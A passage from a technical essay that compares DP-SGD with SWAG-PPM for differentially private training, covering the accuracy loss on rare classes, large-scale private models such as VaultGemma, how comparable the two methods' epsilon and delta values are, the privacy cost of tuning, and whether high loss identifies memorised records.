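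The accounting also covers every intermediate version of the network, as De, Berrada and colleagues noted in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022). BLS could publish all of them at the same ε, while a second draw from SWAG-PPM would double its ε. But an agency that publishes only the final network must still add enough noise to protect all the others.

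The guarantee holds only if the software does what the proof assumes, and in practice it often doesn't. Abadi and colleagues analysed independently drawn batches, but for efficiency they shuffled the data and split it into batches. A radiograph study, *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), drew its noise from an ordinary random number generator and left the software's secure mode off.

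Tuning leaves a bigger gap in the privacy accounting. De and colleagues tried many settings on the same dataset without counting the resulting privacy loss, as is common in this field. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, stress that any such search leaks some information. DP-SGD as usually practised therefore has the same weakness as SWAG-PPM, whose trial runs also went uncounted.

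### Why small classes lose the most

Clipping and noise follow the same rule for every record, but their effect on a class depends on how many records it has. Suppose a file has 5,000 records, the batch size is 500, C and σ are both 1, and the gradients of all records in a class point in the same direction.

| | Common code | Rare code |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the file | 100 | 5 |
| Average number in a batch | 10 | 0.5 |
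| Gradient norm of each record | 0.5 | 20 |
| Share of the pull left after clipping | 100% | 5% |
| Total pull per step without clipping | 5 | 10 |
| Total pull per step with clipping | 5 | 0.5 |
| Noise in that direction | 1 | 1 |

Without clipping, the rare code contributes twice as much to the gradient as the common code because the network makes large errors on it. Ordinary networks learn rare cases through these large contributions. Clipping reduces the rare code's contribution to a tenth of the common code's, and the noise is then twice as large as the rare code's contribution.

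The usual remedy for class imbalance is to give rare classes a larger weight in the loss, but clipping still limits the norm of each enlarged gradient to C.

### Early experiments on unequal cost

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to measure the effect. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 5,851 to 500. A network trained without DP-SGD still recognised 97% of 8s. One trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s, whose training images had not been cut.

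When they tested clipping and noise separately, each gave 93% on the 8s. The network can learn from large gradients despite noise, and it can learn something from small gradients if there is no noise, but small gradients under noise are mostly lost. With both clipping and noise, the average gradient for the 8s was still 110 after 60 epochs, while for the common digits it had fallen to 11. The network was still making large errors on the 8s and could not correct them.

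The same study found similar gaps with face photographs, tweets and wildlife pictures. Group size did not fully explain them, since the private wildlife model did well on reptiles, a fairly small class. Computing power also limited some of these tests. The wildlife model used batches of only 32 images and a single full run, because private training took about four days instead of eight hours.

Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, tested how imbalanced the training data must be for DP-SGD to widen the accuracy gap between groups. They trained networks to detect smiles in 30,000 photographs of celebrities and varied the share of men from 30% down to 0.1%. With 30% men, DP-SGD added about 5 percentage points to the accuracy gap between women and men, both at an ε of 4.98 and at 16.2. With 0.1% men (30 photographs), it added 52 points at an ε of 4.98 and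 19 points at 16.2. Between 30% and 1%, the share of men made little difference. The strictest setting, an ε of 1.15, often had the smallest gap of the private models because accuracy had dropped for everyone. These networks also trained on batches of 32.

The worst results came from medicine. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) predicted deaths in intensive care from the records of 21,877 hospital stays. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.60 at an ε of 3.54. For predicting stays of more than three days, where the two outcomes are about equally common, it fell only from 0.69 to 0.60. The researchers also estimated how much each group of training patients helped the predictions. The patients who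 had died helped most without privacy, but the survivors helped most with it, because there were more of them. Standard measures of fairness between ethnic groups hardly changed, probably because the models were so poor overall.

One result in that study suggests that privacy was not the only cause of the low scores. On 112,120 chest X-rays, a network scored 0.84 without privacy and 0.49 at an ε of 0.84. But it also scored only 0.51 at an ε of 174,000, which guarantees nothing and needs very little noise. That failure points to the way the network was trained, including the clipping, and is weak evidence of how much a meaningful guarantee lowers the score.

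Suriyakumar and colleagues nevertheless rejected giving unusual patients weaker protection. They argued that this could worsen existing biases against minorities and increase their mistrust of medical institutions. Supporters of DP-SGD can use the same argument to defend a uniform guarantee. If Feldman is right about rare records, part of the unequal loss of accuracy comes from the protection itself.

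### Larger batches and pre-trained networks

Defenders reply that the early experiments used settings suited to ordinary training. Batch size matters most. The noise in the average gradient has a norm of about σC√d/B, where d is the number of parameters and B is the batch size. For a network with a million parameters and σ = 1, that is 100 times C with batches of 10, and equal to C with batches of 1,000. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) measured the privacy noise on images and text at 26 to 192 times the upper limit on the ordinary error from using a batch instead of the whole training set. The best batch sizes reduced the noise to between 0.4 and 2.4 times C.

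Larger batches also raise q, so they need a larger σ to keep ε the same. At first σ needs to rise only a little, and doubling the batch nearly halves the noise in the average. Past a batch size of roughly n√(ε/T), σ has to grow about as fast as the batch, so larger batches stop reducing the noise. Reducing it further then requires more records, a larger ε or fewer steps.

De and colleagues raised the best published accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, from 71.7% to 81.4% at an ε of about 8. They used a standard overparameterised network, and their result shows how much the training recipe matters. They trained with large batches, replaced a common component that mixes information between records, and averaged each image's gradient over several altered copies before clipping it. They also averaged the parameters over the course of training, as SWAG does to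 compute its mean.

Pretraining on public images helped even more. At an ε of 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.8% from scratch and 94.7% after pretraining on ImageNet. At an ε of 8, accuracy on ImageNet itself was 32.4% from scratch and 86.7% after pretraining on four billion other images. The same pre-trained network reached 88.5% without privacy. Pretraining teaches the network most of the features the task requires, so training on the private data only has to adjust it, as with the autocoder.

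Berrada and colleagues took the same approach to chest X-rays, using a network pre-trained on everyday photographs. On CheXpert, a set of 224,000 images, the AUC was 0.900 without differential privacy, 0.892 at an ε of 8 and 0.863 at an ε of 1. Over 20 training runs on a second set of 377,000 X-rays, the gaps between patient groups defined by age, sex and race were no larger, on average, than in the non-private network.

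This is good evidence that DP-SGD does not always widen the gaps between groups, but it does not settle the question for rare injury codes. Berrada and colleagues warned that the result may hold only for groups above a minimum size. Their groups were also types of patient, so the network could learn to read one group's X-rays from everyone else's. With a code that has only five reports, the model has to learn the code from those five and its pre-training.

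Careful tuning alone is a less reliable remedy. A 2023 study by de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that the unequal loss of performance disappears if researchers tune the settings for private training instead of copying them from a non-private model. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets at an ε of 5, with up to 384 combinations of settings for each. Tuning often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but it did not reliably remove the gap. The result also depended on the measure. On one income dataset, DP-SGD widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC, the measure the 2023 study used. But Demelius and colleagues tried batches of only 256 and 512, so they did not test larger batches, the defenders' main remedy.

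Other researchers have changed the clipping rule. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth one. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) lets the clipping threshold C adapt during training but stops it from falling so low that minority groups lose their influence. Such rules can be sensitive to their settings. Demelius and colleagues tested an earlier one that scales all gradients together and concluded that it may not be a robust solution.

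### Private training at large scale

*How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide by Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, concludes that private models can often come close to the accuracy of non-private ones, given enough computing power and either a large training set or public data. Later research estimates more precisely how much is enough. For *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, and used the results to predict the best model size, batch size and number of steps for a given budget.

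For the same amount of computing, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With a fixed computing budget and ten million training sequences, a large model trained in batches of 1,295, which is close to the usual non-private advice, gave very poor results at most values of ε. An expert in private training might instead choose a tiny model and batches of 283,061. Extra computing stops helping at some point unless ε or the amount of data grows too. To train a billion-parameter model well, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from about a billion people and an ε of around 10.

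Google used this work to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that was, at its release, the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips, with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. That is about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through a 13-trillion-token dataset.

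The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than one document or one person. The training software split long documents across several sequences and could include the same document up to seven times. By the simple rule for repeated records, a short document with seven copies has an ε of 14. The δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences, which is near the upper limit of normal practice.

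This protection lowered the model's test scores. The table compares them with those of a non-private Google model of about the same size and GPT-2, a model from 2019. All figures are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
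| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers estimate that private training is about five years behind non-private training. The comparison with Gemma 3 is inexact because Gemma 3 was trained on a different mix of data, and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that no exactly matched non-private model exists. The largest loss was in general knowledge, as one would expect if many facts appear only a few times in the training text, though the scores alone are not proof of this. However, Google's test found no memorised text in VaultGemma.

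Most organisations cannot train at this scale, so they start from a public model and fine-tune it privately. The pretraining data then has no protection, which matters if it includes anything sensitive. In one set-up, the 2026 radiograph study used DP-SGD for both pretraining and fine-tuning, with an ε of 7.93 for the pretraining data.

DP-SGD is hardest to use on small datasets. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* had too few articles for the batch sizes that private fine-tuning needs, so it added 20,000 from Wikipedia. The public injury sample has the same problem. Chew and colleagues trained their DP-SGD comparison model on 5,346 records for 30 epochs in batches of 512, or about 313 steps. At an ε of 4, the rough limit on batch size, n√(ε/T), is about 600, so larger batches alone would probably not have helped much.

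The full BLS file of about 3 million records would be a much better fit. With the same q, σ and number of steps, ε would be slightly higher, because a larger file calls for a smaller δ. Each batch would hold about 290,000 records, and the noise in the average gradient would be about 560 times smaller. But a code's influence on the gradient, relative to the noise, depends on its number of records, not its share of the file. Codes that gain hundreds of records would become learnable, while a code that still had only five would be as hard to learn as before.

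## Whether the two epsilons can be compared

In the injury experiment, Chew and colleagues compared SWAG-PPM at an ε of 4.35 with DP-SGD at an ε of 4, which they chose as a rough match. If the two numbers meant the same thing, SWAG-PPM's guarantee would be slightly weaker, allowing a probability ratio of up to 77 instead of 55. The developers' poster on the method describes its guarantee as "on par with DP-SGD", but the 2025 paper warns that the two guarantees differ. The table lists the differences.

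| | SWAG-PPM, ε = 4.35 | DP-SGD, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets covered | The training file, compared with the same file minus one record | Every pair of neighbouring datasets |
| Parameters covered | 500 draws from the fitted distribution | All possible parameters, at every step |
| Meaning of δ | Chance that a whole dataset exceeds ε; shrinks like 1/√n, with no known constant | Allowance of 10⁻⁴ that holds for every dataset |
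| What is composed | Released draws only, here one | Every training step, here about 313 |
| Is tuning charged? | No | No, though the settings came from published advice |
| Does ε depend on the data? | Yes, it comes from the records' losses after training | No, it follows from the batch size, noise, number of steps and δ |

Only the difference in composition favours SWAG-PPM. DP-SGD's ε also covers hundreds of unreleased networks, so it may well overstate what an attacker can learn from the final one. The other differences all make 4.35 a weaker guarantee than it appears.

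### One file and 500 draws

The proof that ε = 2Δ requires the supremum of the weighted loss over every possible file and parameter setting, but Chew and colleagues measured a maximum over 5,346 records and 500 networks. They call the result a local bound and acknowledge that it underestimates the global one. They also note that increasing the number of draws from 500 to 50,000 could never lower the measured maximum.

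The released network is itself one draw, like the 500 used to compute ε. If all 501 are independent and come from the same distribution, the chance that the released network's largest weighted loss exceeds the one used to compute ε is 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. That is 20 times the δ of 10⁻⁴ in the DP-SGD comparison, and it would take about 10,000 draws to match that δ. More draws are feasible on a file this small, but they would only improve the estimate for this file.

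Chew and colleagues defend the local approach by arguing that an agency has one particular database to protect. Allowing for every database it might have held reduces accuracy. But an attacker doesn't know exactly which records are in the file, and differential privacy works by making the possible files hard to tell apart. This requires the same limit to hold whichever file is the real one. A limit measured on the real file doesn't show that it holds for any other, even the same file with one more report.

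### Two meanings of delta

For DP-SGD, the file is fixed, and δ concerns the randomness of training, which comes only from the choice of batches and the noise. *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training*, a tutorial from ICLR Blogposts, gives a sufficient condition for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which is that the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ for all neighbouring datasets. δ is therefore the same for a file containing the grain-dryer report as for any other.

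The theory behind SWAG-PPM uses a different probability. Savitsky and colleagues call their guarantee (ε, π)-probabilistic differential privacy, where π is the probability that the method exceeds ε on a database drawn from the population. If π is 1%, 99 databases in 100 have the stated protection, and in the other one the privacy loss may exceed ε by any amount. The exceptions are likely to be databases with very unusual records, and the guarantee does not limit the privacy loss of workers whose reports are in them.

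They prove that π shrinks to zero as the file grows, under conditions that include a posterior narrowing to a single point. This is why they call the guarantee asymptotic. Chew and colleagues carry it over as a δ of order n^(−1/2), so for large n it is at most some constant times 1/√n. With 5,346 records, 1/√n is 0.014. A constant of 0.01 would make the bound about 0.00014, close to DP-SGD's δ, while a constant of 10 would make it 0.14. The theory doesn't give the constant, and Chew and colleagues said in their 2024 talk that δ is unknown for finite samples.

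More data would help less than a reader might expect from the word "asymptotic", because 1/√n shrinks more slowly than 1/n. A δ should be well below 1/n, since a δ of 1/n permits publishing a random record. DP-SGD's δ of 10⁻⁴ was itself lenient, at just over half of 1/n. In the experiment, 1/√n was 73 times 1/n. On the full BLS file of 3 million records, it would be 0.0006, about 1,700 times 1/n.

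Chew and colleagues tried to work around the missing δ by retraining DP-SGD with much larger values, up to 0.99. With δ at 0.99, a method could publish the entire file 99 times in 100 and still satisfy the definition. DP-SGD's weighted F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.35, still far below SWAG-PPM's 0.75. The choice of δ therefore doesn't explain the accuracy gap in their experiment, but the result doesn't show what SWAG-PPM's own δ is.

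### Weights that depend on other records

The proof also assumes that each record's weight depends on that record alone, so that removing a record changes only one weight. The default weighting rule breaks this assumption because it rescales every loss by the largest and smallest losses in the file. The five-record example shows what happens when the record with a loss of 9 nats is deleted and the other losses stay the same.

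| Largest loss (nats) | Weight, five records | Weight, four records | Weighted loss, five records | Weighted loss, four records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.966 | 0.921 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.568 | 0 | 2.27 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Sum | | | 3.86 | 1.45 |

The deleted record had a weight of 0, so it should have had no influence on the released network. But deleting it reduces the weight of the record with a loss of 4, now the highest in the file, to 0. The reported ε falls from 4.55 to 1.58. The summed weighted loss changes by 2.41 nats, more than the method's bound of 2.27 nats on the change from any one record.

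This breaks the premise of the proof, but it does not prove that the privacy loss exceeds 4.55. Only differences between networks affect the posterior, because a change of 2.41 nats under every candidate network would cancel when the probabilities were rescaled to add up to 1. In this example, an ε of 4.55 covers the deletion. If the losses in the table are the largest possible, removing the worst record changes the log-likelihood by between 0 and 2.41 nats under any network, because the removal can only lower the other weights. The tighter bound for classifiers then limits the probability ratio to e^2.41, or about 11, while an ε of 4.55 allows a ratio of 94.

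The ε of the smaller file is less reliable. Suppose an agency holds the four records and reports an ε of 1.58, which allows a network's chance of release to change by a factor of at most 4.8. Suppose also that there are only two candidate networks, equally probable beforehand, which differ only on the record with a loss of 4. The first network has a loss of 4 nats on that record and the second has almost none. With four records, each network has a 50% chance of release, because the record on which they differ has no weight. Adding the record with a loss of 9 restores that weight to 0.568, and the first network's chance falls to 9%. This is a change by a factor of 5.4, which exceeds the limit. The usual definition covers adding a record as well as removing one, so an ε of 1.58 does not satisfy it here. Savitsky and colleagues define their guarantee only by comparing a file with smaller ones,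 so it does not cover this case.

Chew and colleagues argue that if the file contained a riskier record than any they observed, that record would get a lower weight and so would not raise the largest weighted loss. This isn't always true under the default rule. If the worst record in the example had a loss of 20 nats instead of 9, its own weight would still be 0, but the weight of the record with a loss of 4 would rise to 0.81 and ε would rise to 6.5.

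Weights such as 1/(1 + r), where r is the record's own largest loss, would avoid this, and Savitsky and colleagues' theory also allows them. Deleting one record would then not change the other weights, except through any change in the first fit. The weighted loss r/(1 + r) would always be below 1, so ε would stay below 2 if refitting did not change the losses. But ordinary records would lose more influence. A record with a loss of 1 nat would have a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.91.

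### Does the dependence fade in larger files?

Savitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their weights "mildly" violate the condition. They explain that the weights come from a model fitted to the whole file, so each one depends slightly on all the other records. As the file grows, each record affects the fit less, and the dependence disappears. This is convincing for a simple model, since one household among 6,208 hardly changes an estimate of the income distribution.

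A larger file does not solve the rescaling problem. If the example file held 1,000 copies of each of its three ordinary records, deleting the single worst record would still lower the weight of every record with a loss of 1 from 0.909 to 0.789. The size of the drop depends on the gap between the worst loss and the next worst, which is not necessarily smaller in a larger file. In a well-behaved model with few parameters, most of the resulting change cancels and the posterior becomes only a few per cent wider. But an exact posterior over many parameters would widen in many directions at once, and these small differences add up.

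Savitsky and colleagues also ran a simulation. They generated 400 datasets of counts at each of four sizes (100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 records) from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100. For each dataset they computed the largest loss under three schemes:

- Without weights, it kept rising as the datasets grew.
- With the default weights it rose much less, though it was still drifting up slightly at 6,400 records.
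- In the third scheme, they also set a record's weight to 0 if its weighted loss exceeded a threshold of 3.5. The smallest and largest values across the 400 datasets then quickly closed in on 3.5, with the largest slightly above it.

For files of more than 1,000 records, they suggest using this threshold and multiplying the result by a safety factor of up to 1.05.

The setup partly guarantees the close agreement under the third scheme. The most common count in this distribution has a probability of about 4%, or a loss of 3.2 nats, and a record with that count keeps its full weight. The largest weighted loss therefore can't be much below 3.2 in any dataset, and the threshold keeps it from going much above 3.5. The researchers also chose the threshold using knowledge of similar data. The injury experiment used the default rule without a threshold.

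The simulation also drew every dataset from the same well-behaved distribution, so it gives little evidence about a file with an extraordinary record. It compared the largest losses of separate datasets but did not measure how much the posterior changes when one record is removed. Its results support the claim that ε is fairly stable across typical files for a model with one parameter, which is much weaker than a guarantee for a network with millions of parameters.

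### The cost of tuning

In their 2026 slides, Chew and colleagues do not count the privacy loss from trial runs, although the final settings depend partly on the confidential records. How much this matters depends on how much the choice of settings can reveal about those records.

Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed how the choice of a setting can leak information. They trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial points and tuned one setting. On the original data, raising the setting only reduced accuracy. After they added eight outliers to one class, the best value was about 8, so anyone who saw the chosen value could tell whether the outliers were in the data. They built the example to show this leak, and it took eight outliers. With SWAG-PPM, though, a single record can decide ε. One odd narrative could push a trial run over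 the privacy target and lead the user to lower the slope c or change the number of epochs.

Papernot and Steinke also worked out how much tuning increases ε. If each run is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, releasing the best of a fixed number of runs can increase ε to as much as the sum of all the runs' epsilons. The increase is much smaller if the number of runs is random. With a suitable distribution, releasing the best run satisfies 2ε-differential privacy, however many runs there are on average. They conclude that in practice tuning may double or even triple ε, and suggest that researchers who find this prohibitive state the guarantee both with and without tuning.

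The result holds only if every candidate run has a known privacy limit and the user does not choose later settings in response to earlier results. The SWAG-PPM tuning procedure meets neither condition. In the example on the slides, the first run has a local ε of 18.5, and the user adjusts the settings after seeing each result. Even if 18.5 were a valid limit for every run, doubling it would give 37, compared with a target of 10.

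Stopping as soon as ε meets the target also biases the reported ε downward. Each ε is a maximum over a limited number of draws, so a user who keeps trying is more likely to stop on a run whose draws missed a spike.

Researchers who use DP-SGD also often leave out the privacy loss from tuning, but they have a way to calculate it. Under the simple rule for δ = 0, accounting for tuning would raise ε from 4 to 8. Tuning probably matters less for the published comparison than for the planned BLS release, because Chew and colleagues used default or recommended settings for both methods.

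Some ways of tuning lose less privacy. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, tuned on a random subset of the data and extrapolated the best settings to the full dataset, which gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than Papernot and Steinke's method. BLS could also tune on the public injury reports, which resemble its own file, without reducing its respondents' privacy. It would still have to measure ε on the confidential file and accept the result without readjusting the settings.

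### Accounting for each record separately

A fairer comparison would measure both methods on the same dataset. DP-SGD's usual accounting assumes that every record's gradient reaches the clipping threshold at every step. In practice many gradients are smaller, and a gradient at half the threshold adds only about a quarter as much Rényi divergence.

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the actual gradient norms to compute an ε for each record, without changing the training. On CIFAR-10, the individual values ran from 1.0 to the worst-case ε of 7.8, with a median of 6.7. About 35% of the records were at the worst-case value, compared with only about 3% on MNIST, an easier task.

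Records with a higher final loss had higher individual ε values, up to the maximum, and the correlation between ε and the logarithm of the loss was above 0.9. Cats, the class that the network recognised least well, had an average ε 44% higher than automobiles, which it recognised best. DP-SGD gives every record the same formal limit, but the records on which the model performs worst also tend to be the least private within that limit.

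These values are calculated as if the sequence of networks seen during training were fixed. In *Gradients Look Alike*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) object that this gives a weaker guarantee, because the sequence is random and depends on the record. They fixed one dataset and one record to add or remove, and proved a bound based on the expected privacy loss at each step. Estimating that loss means repeating the training several times. For some records in standard datasets, the resulting ε was less than a tenth of the usual one. Bounds were better for records with many similar neighbours than for outliers, and better for correctly classified records than for misclassified ones. Each bound covers only one pair of datasets, so it is more like SWAG-PPM's figure.

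Chew and colleagues did not calculate individual ε values for their DP-SGD model. On this evidence, common injuries would probably have values well below 4, while rare ones would stay close to it. The largest value in the file, which is what SWAG-PPM reports, might therefore still be close to 4. But DP-SGD's limit of 4 would also hold for every dataset, whereas SWAG-PPM reports 4.35 for this file and has no global limit of known size.

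The same calculation gives a very different pattern for SWAG-PPM. In the five-record example, twice each record's weighted loss is 0.4, 1.0, 1.8, 4.5 and 0, so the strangest record, with a value of 0, appears to be perfectly protected. That zero leaves out the record's effect on the other weights, which is the 2.41 nats in the table above. A fair individual value would require recomputing all the weights without the record and comparing the two posteriors.

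Yu and colleagues point out that individual ε values are also confidential, because they depend on private data. The researchers could publish the average and several quantiles for an extra ε of 0.1, with errors of about 1%. A maximum is harder to publish safely, because one record can determine it. In the five-record example, someone who knew the other four records could tell that the fifth was in the file if the published ε was 4.55 instead of 1.58.

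Individual accounting can also be part of a guarantee that holds for every dataset. Yu and colleagues describe a filter, designed by Vitaly Feldman and Tijana Zrnic, that gives every record the same privacy budget and lets it stay in training until it has used that budget up. Records with large gradients use it up faster, so unusual records would tend to drop out first. Like SWAG-PPM, the filter limits the influence of hard records and preserves more of that of easy ones, but the agency fixes the budget before it looks at the data.

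Even when two epsilons have exactly the same meaning, equal values do not predict equal leakage. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models using DP-SGD with different settings but the same ε and δ, and found that the models differed significantly in how much they memorised.

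## Whether high loss marks the records that are memorised

SWAG-PPM computes each record's largest loss across the posterior draws. In the first round this loss sets the record's weight, and in the second it determines ε. Both uses assume that the records most in need of protection have high losses.

### Isolated records

Savitsky and colleagues treat a record's log-likelihood as its relative risk of identification. A record with few others near it is easier for an intruder to find, and a model fitted to the whole file gives it a low probability. The income data fit this description well. The income model is a smooth distribution that can hardly form a narrow peak at one very rich household, so that household has a high loss whether or not it is in the file.

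Research on neural networks supports part of the premise. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how often an attacker could tell whether a given image had been in the training data (membership inference). The most exposed images were generally outliers, and some were mislabelled. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern under DP-SGD, where images with a higher final loss had weaker individual protection.

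Some researchers assume that high-loss records are the ones memorised. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) estimated memorisation by removing only the hardest 5% of training examples, because these seemed the most likely to be memorised. This choice was a shortcut to avoid retraining for every example, so it is not evidence for the assumption.

### Loss with and without the record

These findings concern the kind of record that is at risk, but they do not show that such a record still has a high loss after a network has memorised it. Under Feldman's definition, a network has memorised a record if it predicts the record well after training on it but would predict it badly otherwise. A memorised record therefore has a low loss under the network that trained on it, and this is the only loss that SWAG-PPM measures.

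The table compares three invented narratives in a file whose losses run from 0.05 to 9 nats. It assumes that each narrative's loss is the same under every draw.

| Narrative | Probability of correct code, trained without it | Probability, trained with it | Memorisation | Loss, trained with it | Default weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary knife cut | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Unusual, memorised | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 1 |
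| Unusual, not learned | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.67 |

The memorised narrative keeps its full weight, while the one the network failed to learn loses a third of its weight. In a network that can fit every record, a high loss on a record after training mostly means that the network has not fitted it yet.

The simplest membership attack uses loss in the opposite direction, guessing that a text was in the training data if its loss is low. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) compares several attacks on fine-tuned language models. On seven models of the same general type as the autocoder's, the simple attack had an AUC of 0.622, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Subtracting the loss under the original pre-trained model raised this to 0.760, and a classifier trained on detailed comparisons between the fine-tuned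 and pre-trained models reached 0.908. The most useful information was how fine-tuning had changed the predictions, although loss alone reached 0.867 on one other type of model.

An attacker who downloaded the autocoder could also download the DistilRoBERTa model it started from. That model cannot assign injury codes before fine-tuning, so the attacker would need a different model for comparison, such as one trained on the public injury reports.

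### A nine-digit secret

The measured ε can be far from the real privacy loss. Suppose an agency trains a text generator on a file in which one record contains a nine-digit identity number and another contains the same number in garbled form. If the first record is left out of training, 0.01% of the posterior mass lies on networks that have learned from the garbled record to give the number a probability of 0.99. All the other networks give it a probability of 10⁻⁹, the same as a blind guess.

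Now add the record at full weight. Each network's posterior probability is multiplied by the probability it gives the number:

- memorising networks: 10⁻⁴ × 0.99 = 9.9 × 10⁻⁵
- all others: 0.9999 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁹

After rescaling, the memorising networks have 99.999% of the mass. Their share has risen by a factor of about 10,000 (natural logarithm 9.2), and the share of the networks that have not memorised the number has fallen by an even larger factor, about 99,000 (natural logarithm 11.5).

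SWAG-PPM's calculation would almost always miss this. The record's loss under a memorising network is 0.01 nats. Twice that is 0.02, so the first round would give the record a weight close to 1, and the second would detect no problem. Only a draw from the other networks, where the loss is 20.7 nats, would reveal the problem. Those networks hold about 0.001% of the mass, so 500 exact draws would have about a 0.5% chance of including one. It would take about 69,000 draws to have an even chance.

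A low weight does protect the number, if the record gets one:

| Record weight | Share of mass on memorising networks | Log ratio for a memorising network | The record's ε as usually measured from 500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 9.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 8.9 | 20.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.7% | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.08% | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 0 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.1, the released network would almost certainly not have memorised the number, and the measured ε of 4.1 is safely above the true log ratio. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 makes the record somewhat safer, but not safe enough. It also raises the measured ε in the last column from 0.02 to 20.7, because the draws now include networks that have not memorised the number. An agency that tuned the weight by comparing the measured ε of these two runs would therefore choose a weight of 1, which protects the record less.

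This result depends on the garbled copy. Suppose all numbers are equally likely and nothing else in the file points to the right one. A network can give a high probability to only one number, so on average no more than a billionth of the mass can be on networks that favour the right one. Adding the record would then raise the share of networks that memorise it to about 50%. Any 500 exact draws would include many networks with a loss of 20.7 nats, so the record would get a very low weight. The method therefore works for a truly random secret when the posterior is exact.

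It would usually work for injury codes too. If the networks that have not learned a narrative spread their probability evenly over 153 codes, their loss on it is only 5.0 nats. Such networks would be rarer than one draw in 500 only if more than three quarters of the posterior mass favoured the right code even without the record, in which case the record is hardly memorised.

But SWAG only approximates the posterior, by fitting a Gaussian around a single training run that included the record. If that run ended in a region where the networks have memorised the record, nearly all the draws may come from that region, even if an exact posterior would place much of its mass elsewhere. The objection is therefore much stronger against SWAG-PPM than against posterior sampling in general.

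### Measuring loss earlier in training

If memorisation starts late enough, the procedure could be changed so that the weights come from a network that has not memorised anything yet. The published version does not do this. In the injury experiment, the first set of draws came after 30 epochs, so the network had already trained on every record about 30 times.

*Memory Dial* (2026), which trained language models with an adjustable pressure to memorise, gives some support. The gap in loss between training examples and unseen ones was negligible for about the first 40% of training and clearly visible by 60% to 70%. In a run like that, a record's loss measured a third of the way through would be close to its loss under a network trained without it.

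An average over all training examples can hide a few that the network memorises much sooner. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, 2026) looked for such examples in Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and saved intermediate versions. They compared the loss on sequences that the finished model could continue word for word with the loss on sequences that it could not. In the one-billion-parameter model, the two losses separated after 256 steps for text that occurred more than five times in the training data and after 1,000 steps for rarer text, both within the first 1% of training.

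*A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) found a smaller difference in models that generate rows of data. On three datasets, the 5% of records that the models memorised most were also memorised slightly earlier than the others. So there may be the least time to measure loss for the records that most need a low weight.

There may not be one right moment for all records either. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, lists predicting which sequences a model will memorise as an open problem. It cites evidence that models absorb new text best 10% to 20% of the way through training, and other evidence that memorisation scores jump at the end.

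Cross-validation would avoid the question of timing. An agency could split the file into ten parts, train ten networks, each without one part, and take each record's loss from the network trained without it. The identity number would then have a loss of about 20.7 nats and a very low weight. Records that no network can learn would also get low weights, which would reduce accuracy only slightly.

This takes ten more training runs, for a method that is already about 40 times slower than ordinary training. It also makes the theory harder to apply, because the proof requires a record's weight to depend on that record alone, and every weight would come from a network trained on other records. A record with a duplicate in another part of the file would still look safe.

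### Spikes in the largest loss

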